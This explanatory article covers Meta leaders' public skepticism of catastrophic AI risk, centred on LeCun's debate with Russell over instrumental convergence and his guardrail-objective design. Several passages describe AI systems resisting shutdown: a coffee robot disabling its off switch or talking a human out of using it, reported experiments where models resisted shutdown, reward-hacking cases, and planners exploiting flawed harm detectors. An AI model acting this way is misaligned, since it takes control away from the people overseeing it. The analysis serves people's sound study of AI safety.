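# Meta AI leadership's public skepticism of catastrophic AI risk

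## Who spoke for Meta, and what they were disputing

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the world's largest AI developers. For about a decade, its leaders were also the best-known skeptics of catastrophic AI risk among the heads of large AI companies. They told interviewers, audiences and governments that the fear was premature or confused, and sometimes that the people voicing it stood to gain from it. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI. By November 2026, Meta had a chief AI officer who publicly doubted that people could keep control of the technology.

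### The speakers

Yann LeCun did most of the talking. A French computer scientist and a professor at New York University, he has worked since the 1980s on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Few of his colleagues believed in the approach then, but almost all of modern AI now rests on it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on it. Facebook, as Meta was then called, chose him in December 2013 to head its new AI lab, according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). He spent five years as founding director of the lab, known as FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to his farewell post, which The Decoder covered in *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that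 he would leave at the end of the year, according to an internal memo reported in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

LeCun was a researcher and argued in his own name, often on social media. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has the final say over what the company builds and releases, and he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

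Two policy chiefs presented the company's position to governments. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, joined in 2018 to lead its lobbying and became president for global affairs in 2022. Joel Kaplan replaced him in January 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Kaplan had been at the company since 2011. Before that, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*, he was deputy chief of staff for policy in George W. Bush's White House.

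Alexandr Wang joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer, leading a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. At nineteen, he had founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers (Meta, *Alexandr Wang*). His published views on risk already differed greatly from LeCun's. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published three months before he joined, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) listed loss of control over AI among the threats governments should plan for, and warned that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction warning that Meta's leaders had not signed.

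### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or comparable large-scale harm that is hard to reverse. People might misuse a system, for example to design a pathogen, or a system might act outside human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A sound argument that AI will not exterminate humanity may not rule out an epidemic engineered with its help, so it matters which of the two risks a speaker is denying.

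Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of the evidence, links this danger to future systems that can evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist attempts to switch them off. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the report found that current systems were not advanced enough in these abilities for a loss of control to occur, and that experts disagreed about how likely one was. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

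Much of the dispute since 2022 has concerned large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama and Muse are all built on them. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Publishing the weights is called an open-weights release, though Meta usually says "open source". Outsiders can then modify the model as they like, and the developer cannot recall it.

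After Meta gave Llama away in 2023, one Stanford researcher likened the release to putting a grenade within everyone's reach in a grocery store. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun answered that open models had been around for several years without massive misuse for disinformation, cyberattacks or pathogens, and he compared such scenarios to the plots of James Bond villains. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported the launch of a later model on 8 April 2026, which Meta kept closed. Wang, by contrast with LeCun, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

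### The case for alarm

LeCun and Zuckerberg were disputing people who argue roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and they may succeed. Such a system's goals would be shaped by training rather than written line by line by developers, and nobody can yet inspect the result with confidence. If its goals differed even slightly from the intended ones, it would have reason, even without malice, to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal (the literature calls this instrumental convergence). If it were also more capable than its overseers, they might not get a chance to learn from an accident and try again. Well before that point, a weaker model could help a small group build a biological weapon. Companies and states are racing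 one another, which leaves little time for caution. On this view, even a modest probability of an outcome this bad is enough to justify serious work now.

Hinton and Bengio are the best-known people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and their standing made it hard for LeCun to present the worry as an outsider's. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Digital Trends reported that when CBS asked him about the likelihood of AI "wiping out humanity", he replied, "That's not inconceivable". Bengio said that the AI systems of the time were nowhere near posing an existential risk, and LeCun said the same to TIME, so the three laureates disagreed about machines that no one had yet built. Others who share the worry include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. LeCun said Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence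 with one small flaw would escape control as soon as someone turned it on.

### The extinction statement and Meta's absence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

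Nobody from Meta's leadership was among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the companies whose executives had signed and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The New York Times noted LeCun's absence the same day. A later version of the list of notable signatories, in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, includes two co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk announced that July, but still shows no one with a Meta affiliation. Zuckerberg, LeCun, Clegg and Kaplan are not on it, and neither is Wang, who was then running Scale AI. The list covers only prominent names, so it does not show whether any of Meta's engineers signed.

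A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks. LeCun made his view clear two weeks later at a Meta event in Paris, where he called worries about an existential threat "preposterous" (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). Zuckerberg's silence on the statement is much weaker evidence of his reasons.

### Four claims under one word

"Skepticism" covers at least four claims in this dispute. Each needs different evidence, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

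One argument is that AI will not want power. LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued to TIME that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but live mostly alone and have no use for it. This only partly answers the claim that a capable AI system would start to gather resources, because people who make that claim base it on the usefulness of resources, not on an instinct for rank.

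LeCun also claimed that engineers can make advanced AI safe, though not that it would be safe by default. He called safety a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because no good design for a superintelligent system existed yet. He compared the problem to making jet airliners reliable, which took decades of careful refinement. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during that refinement. LeCun proposed hard-wiring objectives into the system so that it could not produce an output that broke them, and he thought choosing these objectives would resemble writing laws for people.

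Of the four claims, the forecast that dangerous AI is far off is the easiest to check against events. LeCun admitted to TIME that he was surprised by how well LLMs worked, but he called them an "off-ramp" on the way to truly intelligent machines and denied that more size and data would bring them to human level. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* cites his earlier post that a system smarter than a house cat should come before any worry about superintelligence.

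LeCun also argued that the warnings serve the companies that give them. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying" for regulatory capture, meaning rules that leading firms shape to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), the catastrophe he feared was a few companies controlling AI. Even if he was right about their motives, AI could still be dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning. The same suspicion applies to LeCun, who told TIME that working at Meta colored his opinion "to some extent".

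LeCun held all four claims. Zuckerberg did not, and the two men differed most clearly over timing. In an internal June 2025 memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight", so he could not base his confidence on the technology being remote. He later gave a political reason, that many people and institutions with capable AI would hold one another in check. Clegg and Kaplan had the narrower task of arguing over what governments should regulate, and their statements seldom depend on what an artificial mind would want.

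Wang fits the label of skeptic least. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X on 22 November 2026, in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quoted at length. He thinks models are no longer limited by intelligence but by know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. In the quoted passages, he doesn't attribute a will to power to the machines. His concern is that progress would outrun what people can understand or monitor, so he could accept everything LeCun said about orangutans and still be worried.

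Wang's immediate evidence was a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic had produced with Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote that the work was still unchecked, while The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that it had passed several computer checks. Wang still thought a good outcome was possible if the whole industry left what he called its "default path". The Free Press Journal noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

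### Main statements and events, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Zuckerberg, in a live Facebook broadcast, calls talk of AI doomsday scenarios irresponsible. |
| 2018 | LeCun moves from running FAIR to the post of chief AI scientist. Clegg joins the company. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. No Meta leader signs. |
| June 2023 | LeCun calls existential worries "preposterous" in Paris and, later in the month, argues the skeptical side in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. |
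| October 2023 | LeCun accuses the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. |
| October 2024 | LeCun tells the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat is "complete B.S." |
| January 2025 | Kaplan replaces Clegg as head of global affairs. |
| June 2025 | Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence is "coming into sight" and appoints Wang chief AI officer. |
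| 19 November 2025 | LeCun tells colleagues that he will leave at the end of the year. |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, and keeps the weights closed. |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang writes that superintelligence "is arriving" and doubts that people can control it if it improves itself without constraint. |

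## The argument that intelligence brings no desire to dominate

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that AI will not want power, an argument he had been making for years. In September 2019, he and Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece in Scientific American. Much of what they wrote about evolution is plausible, but Stuart Russell publicly disputed their conclusions from it in an argument on Facebook.

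### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, without specifying what that goal is. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which gave even those with the simplest nervous systems a survival instinct. Intelligence also helped our ancestors, who were often violent primates, gain social rank. LeCun and Zador thought this was why people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They argued that because AI systems never went through natural selection, they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

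LeCun and Zador drew their supporting evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador also cited solitary orangutans, which LeCun later described to TIME. They concluded that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

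They expected armies to use AI as a weapon and even imagined a third world war fought by superintelligent robots under human command. Their argument is about loss of control and does not rule out harm from misuse.

The Decoder's *'Apex species'* covered a post in which LeCun wrote that he had no doubt AI would one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain. He argued that humans would still be the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda. Political and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, he wrote, and most of those staff have no desire to take their place. He said designers would make AI like those staff. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to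 kill humans* (2023).

The examples of Einstein and the clever employee are weak evidence because they compare people with other people, whose abilities differ fairly little. The gap between us and a machine that outperformed humans at everything would be more like the gap between orangutans and us. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and farmland, without any desire to dominate the animals.

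LeCun's claim also grew stronger over time. In 2019 he argued that AI would have no drive to dominate unless somebody put one in. He later posted that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", according to Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, and he told the Financial Times that developers could give AI systems "moral character". The later claim depends on developers designing a drive to submit that works, rather than simply leaving out a drive to dominate.

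### The coffee robot

The main reply is instrumental convergence, which does not depend on instinct. In his 2012 version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that aims such as staying switched on help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", he told Vanity Fair, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programmed it to. He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun took that as being called stupid, and said so when the two debated on Facebook under a link LeCun had posted to the Scientific American piece. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* archives their exchange.

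A reader named Elliot Olds started the exchange by writing that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, and that he had never seen LeCun address this. Russell then made the point mathematically with a toy Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, even though nothing in the model represents hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

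Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee, and you can then turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appeared, much as education and laws shape people.
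4. Physics limits any machine and leaves it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time with similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

He said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build such machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives".

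Zador disputed that attacking the human was optimal. He argued that a robot that was less than omnipotent would risk retaliation, while an omnipotent one would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that switching off the human is the optimal solution in the model as he had defined it. He also objected to the force field, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes that safety researchers are trying to avoid.

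LeCun compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another participant, likewise asked why we would build machines out of line with our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. His example was social media software that maximizes clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given a system with billions of users the wrong objective and then needed to replace it.

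LeCun found the episode unremarkable because people correct side effects when they emerge. He thought both sides agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision, and people must revise them when harm appears. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that no one could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. He considered that risk low, writing that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity.

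Bengio, who was in effect moderating, thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell might not. When LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI could set the first system's objectives, Bengio replied that the models already trained to act as judges in machine learning tend to be biased. He also worried that there would be less warning and less time to react, because mistakes had been local while agents were weak, but stronger agents would exploit flaws more easily and do more damage.

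### What an added penalty has to do

Russell gave no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates LeCun's fix. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish, so its expected value is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A machine that maximizes expected value will therefore disable the switch and gain 0.09. Any penalty above 0.09 for touching the switch removes the incentive, so LeCun is right about this case.

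If the task is worth V, the chance of a switch-off is p and disabling the switch loses the robot c, then the robot does better by disabling it whenever pV is greater than c. A penalty for disabling the switch must exceed pV − c to prevent this. With the same p and c, a task worth 10 needs a penalty above 0.99, eleven times what was enough for the coffee. Several of the arguments on Facebook change one of these quantities. Zador's retaliation raises c, and in the coffee example the robot leaves the switch alone once c passes 0.1. That protection weakens as a system gets better at avoiding retaliation. LeCun's first answer correctly sets V to zero after delivery, but it doesn't remove the incentive during the errand, and a goal like making money on the stock market has no delivery.

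LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired ones, and again cited orangutans. This difference does not exist in a machine that simply maximizes expected value. The incentive toward the switch is worth 0.09, and whether that is weak depends on the value of the competing options. He may still be right about other kinds of machines.

The harder problem is that a penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. Suppose they set it at 0.10, and the robot can also talk the person out of ever using the switch, at a loss of 0.02.

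| Option | Value without a penalty | Value with a penalty of 0.10 for touching the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Talk the person out of using it | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The penalty works as intended and the robot takes the other route. Designers could instead penalize everything that makes a switch-off less likely, but then they have to specify what counts, because working quickly and making good coffee both make a switch-off less likely.

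Even in small systems, designers overlook ways a program can pursue its goal. Thorstad (2026), himself a critic of the alarm about AI, collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One program was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when released, so it turned the brick on end and let it fall. A third learned in training to open chests with keys, and in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests.

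LeCun's answer to unforeseen routes was to revise the objective. This works well in the bucket example, where someone notices the problem and changes the reward. It is less reliable for a capable planner with a fixed objective. Any change to that objective lowers the expected value of its plans as it currently scores them, so the planner has the same incentive to resist an update as to resist being switched off. Russell wanted to drop the fixed objective and build systems that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing whatever they are unsure of. LeCun kept explicit terms in the objective and later developed them into what he calls guardrail objectives.

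### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, a researcher who later studied the question formally, thought the Facebook debate might disorient a newcomer. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he complained that nobody had seen that they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the world and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. Russell had shown that seeking power can be optimal. Zador had addressed only the extreme case, and thought killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

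In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite LeCun and Zador for the view that the fear of machines seeking power comes from treating them as if they were people. They set out to test this view with Markov decision processes (MDPs) like Russell's. In an MDP, a reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible.

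They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay put, so it gets one draw, and the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3.

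In the theorems, "most" reward functions is a claim about the versions produced by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If one action leads to a region where the agent can do everything it could do after a second action, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions on the layout, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. For example, if an agent can stay forever in any of four places, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids ending up in shutdown in the other three-quarters.

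Turner and colleagues had proved a bound of "at least half" for their own toy world, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises it to at least three-quarters. The paper also suggests that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach many states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

This result answers the charge of anthropomorphism because it follows from the layout of the environment and assumes nothing about instincts. But it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, even when they are superhuman. Turner tried to close that gap in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by extending the theory to learned policies.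 The count also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture in the original paper, where Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems support the first claim, but he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third.

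Thorstad also doubts that counting the ways to shuffle rewards among outcomes can predict anything. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal for most reward functions. So either this simple trick solves the shutdown problem, or we can infer little from the number of states about what a sensible agent would do. His other example is a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The man would rob her if the values he puts on the two outcomes were swapped, but that does not make it a matter of luck that he helps her. His upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for machines.

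The Dreamland case undermines any forecast that rests on the count alone. The appeal to training is a different argument because it depends on how well training works, and training also produced the bucket and the falling brick. Thorstad shows that nobody has proved catastrophic power-seeking, but he does not show that it is unlikely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two. It finds truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but also limits on what the idea can predict. It expects the idea to predict behavior better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Zador's point about retaliation fails in that situation, because nobody would be able to retaliate.

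### From toy worlds to language models

In 2019 LeCun argued that the whole discussion was about machines nobody knew how to build, and that until somebody had the beginnings of a design, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective, so it could not depart from what it had learned.

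Bengio had partly agreed with him, calling the two sides' concerns quite different from Terminator stories and saying it seemed reasonable to expect a solution in time. By April 2025 he was more worried. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk on AI agents, he warned of self-preservation, deception and loss of control, and proposed building systems that seek understanding and pursue no goals of their own. In 2026 he reported that advanced AI systems had tried to resist shutdown in controlled experiments, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

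A skeptic can fairly call such experiments contrived, because the experimenters choose the goal, the threat to it and the means of escape. The model may also be imitating a familiar story from its training data. The results do not show how often a deployed system would act the same way, but they are evidence against any unqualified claim that a machine that never evolved will not act to preserve itself.

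Language models also complicate the premise about evolution. They did not evolve through natural selection, but they learn from the writing of humans, who did, and that writing is full of ambition and fear of death. A model could learn to imitate such behavior without anyone deciding to build it in.

The same writing contains a great deal of moral sense, and Thorstad puts weight on this. Borrowing a scenario from Russell, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused, explaining that its goal was to save lives without causing needless harm. Thorstad infers that advanced systems will not read instructions as crudely as the coffee robot does. This is plausible for ordinary misunderstandings, but a model's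 answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than an agent's behavior when a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

### No innate drive, but still an incentive

LeCun and Zador were probably right that intelligence alone does not produce a desire to dominate. The claim now needs a qualification for systems trained on human text, which may imitate that desire. Even without it, a machine with a goal could have an incentive to stay switched on or gain resources. The coffee robot has no drives, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. LeCun's own remedy assumes that such an incentive exists, since the penalty he proposed is meant to deter it. How strong the incentive would be in a trained system, and whether it would ever be strong enough to threaten humanity, is still in dispute. The orangutan example cannot settle this, because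 the answer depends on what training produces and on whether the safeguards LeCun took for granted would work in a machine more capable than the people who built them.

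## The argument that safety is ordinary engineering

Besides arguing that machines would have no wish for power, LeCun argued that engineers would make advanced AI safe as they had made other dangerous machines safe, by building it, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. In June 2023 he told reporters that people feared AI because they could not imagine how anyone would make it safe. According to a BBC report republished by 21st Century Chronicle, he compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets later became "incredibly reliable and safe", he said, and he expected the same of AI.

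### The turbojet analogy

LeCun often compared AI safety to aircraft safety, though the details varied. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes a version set in 1920, in which safety comes through "a process of iterative refinement", as it did with cars and airplanes. In his TIME interview, he set the comparison in 1960 and said it would be a mistake to imagine that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people on board without testing it, and hope for the best. He thought people who feared an immediate AI takeover were assuming that AI engineers would be just as foolish.

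The analogy is a good answer to anyone who argues that AI cannot be made safe because nobody can yet say how. Nobody in 1930 could have described what keeps a modern jet engine from failing, but engineers later worked it out. However, LeCun chose a technology that succeeded, and present ignorance is weak evidence about whether a technology can be made safe. Nobody in 1930 could say how to make hydrogen airships safe for passengers either, and airlines gave them up after the Hindenburg burned in 1937.

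Refinement worked for jets because the industry survived the failures, and engineers noticed them and could correct them before building the next version. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, is an example. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, killing everyone aboard. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that the metal had fatigued. Later designs allowed for fatigue.

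LeCun expected these conditions to hold for AI because progress would be gradual. He told the BBC that researchers might first build a system as capable as a rat's brain, which would not take over the world and would still run in a data center "with an off switch". If dangerous flaws show up in systems too weak to do much harm, engineers can learn from them safely.

But some flaws may not show up until a system is powerful. Unlike a jet engine, an AI system that can recognize a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, so developers learn less from a passed test. Loss of control is also, by definition, a failure that people cannot correct. The analogy therefore assumes that the worst failure will not be among the early ones, and LeCun's critics doubt that assumption.

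The pace of development matters too. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) grants that market demand may produce some safety, since customers who rely on AI for critical work will pay for it. But it concludes that existing systems alone cannot be trusted to make AI safe, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and technical safety work takes time. LeCun himself says that airliners needed decades of refinement, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

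Other branches of engineering rely less on trial and error. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that a reactor is safe before starting it. Robinson and LeCun could agree that AI safety is an engineering problem and still disagree about how much of it people must solve in advance.

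### Safety by construction

LeCun also proposed a design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and in later talks called it objective-driven AI. Its central part is a world model, a learned component that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The system uses these predictions to compare possible plans before acting.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) described how the parts fit together. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. A task objective measures how far the result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, add a cost for unsafe states. The system then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

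One way to write this is that the planner chooses the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(T−1) that minimize

C(s_T) + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

- s₀ is the current state as the perception module estimates it, and sₜ is the predicted state after t steps.
- aₜ is the action at step t, and T is the number of steps the system plans ahead.
- f is the world model, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state.
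- C is the task cost, here measured on the final state.
- Gᵢ is the cost from guardrail number i, and wᵢ is the weight that designers give it. The sum runs over every guardrail and every predicted state from 1 to T.

The guardrail penalties apply along the whole path, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state incurs them even if it ends well. LeCun noted that engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to run industrial machinery. For long tasks, he proposed planning at several levels, each with its own guardrails. A trip from New York University to Paris starts as a plan to reach an airport and then a plane, and lower levels work out how to get down to the street and into a taxi. Since the world is never fully predictable, the planner can also prepare for the worst case instead of the average one.

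LeCun thought the system would be controllable because its designers could state what they wanted as objectives, which the system would have to satisfy each time it chose an action. This is what he meant when he told TIME that the guardrails would hold "by construction".

An LLM has no such step. It produces text one piece at a time, and LeCun argued that each piece brings some risk of leaving the range of acceptable answers. Developers correct its behavior by training it further on examples. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun objected that possible questions are endless, so some will always be unlike any training example. In his slides, he therefore aimed to make systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

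The contrast has become less sharp. LeCun told Manyika that some newer systems, which he no longer considered pure LLMs, generate many answers and use a separate neural network to rate them and pick the best. That is also a search guided by a score. A developer could make safety part of the rating, but the result would depend on how good the rater is. The same is true of LeCun's guardrails whenever they have to recognize something as complicated as harm to a person.

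### When a guardrail misses the harm

Suppose a planner has two plans. One is harmful but does the job well, with a task cost of 2. The other is harmless but less effective, with a task cost of 5. The harmful plan's true guardrail cost is 10, and the guardrail has a weight of 1. No simple sensor measures harm, so the system relies on a learned detector, which is flawed and registers a guardrail cost of only 1.

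| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost the detector registers | Total the planner compares | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The planner picks the harmful plan because its estimated cost is 3, compared with 5 for the alternative, although its true cost is 12. Only the detector has failed, so a better search would just find the harmful plan faster.

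Designers could give the guardrail more weight. At a weight of 4, the harmful plan scores 6 and ranks below the harmless one. But if the detector also gives the harmless plan a false reading of 1, no weight can change the order. A strict rule that rejects any plan with a reading above 2 does not help either, because the harmful plan has a reading of 1.

The strict rule does solve a different problem, which arises even with a perfect detector. If harm only adds a weighted penalty to a plan's cost, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A planner that minimizes total cost will choose a harmful plan with a total of 12 over the only harmless plan, with a total of 13. LeCun's words to TIME suggest an absolute limit, which would rule out the harmful plan, provided the detector worked.

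The world model can cause the same failure. The guardrails evaluate predicted states, so if the model does not predict that a plan will injure someone, even a flawless detector will miss the injury.

A more capable planner needs a more accurate detector, because searching more plans makes it more likely to find a harmful one that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one harmful plan in a thousand, independently of the others. A planner that considers ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that passes. A planner that considers ten thousand is almost certain to find one, and if harmful shortcuts tend to score well on the task objective, it will often choose an undetected one.

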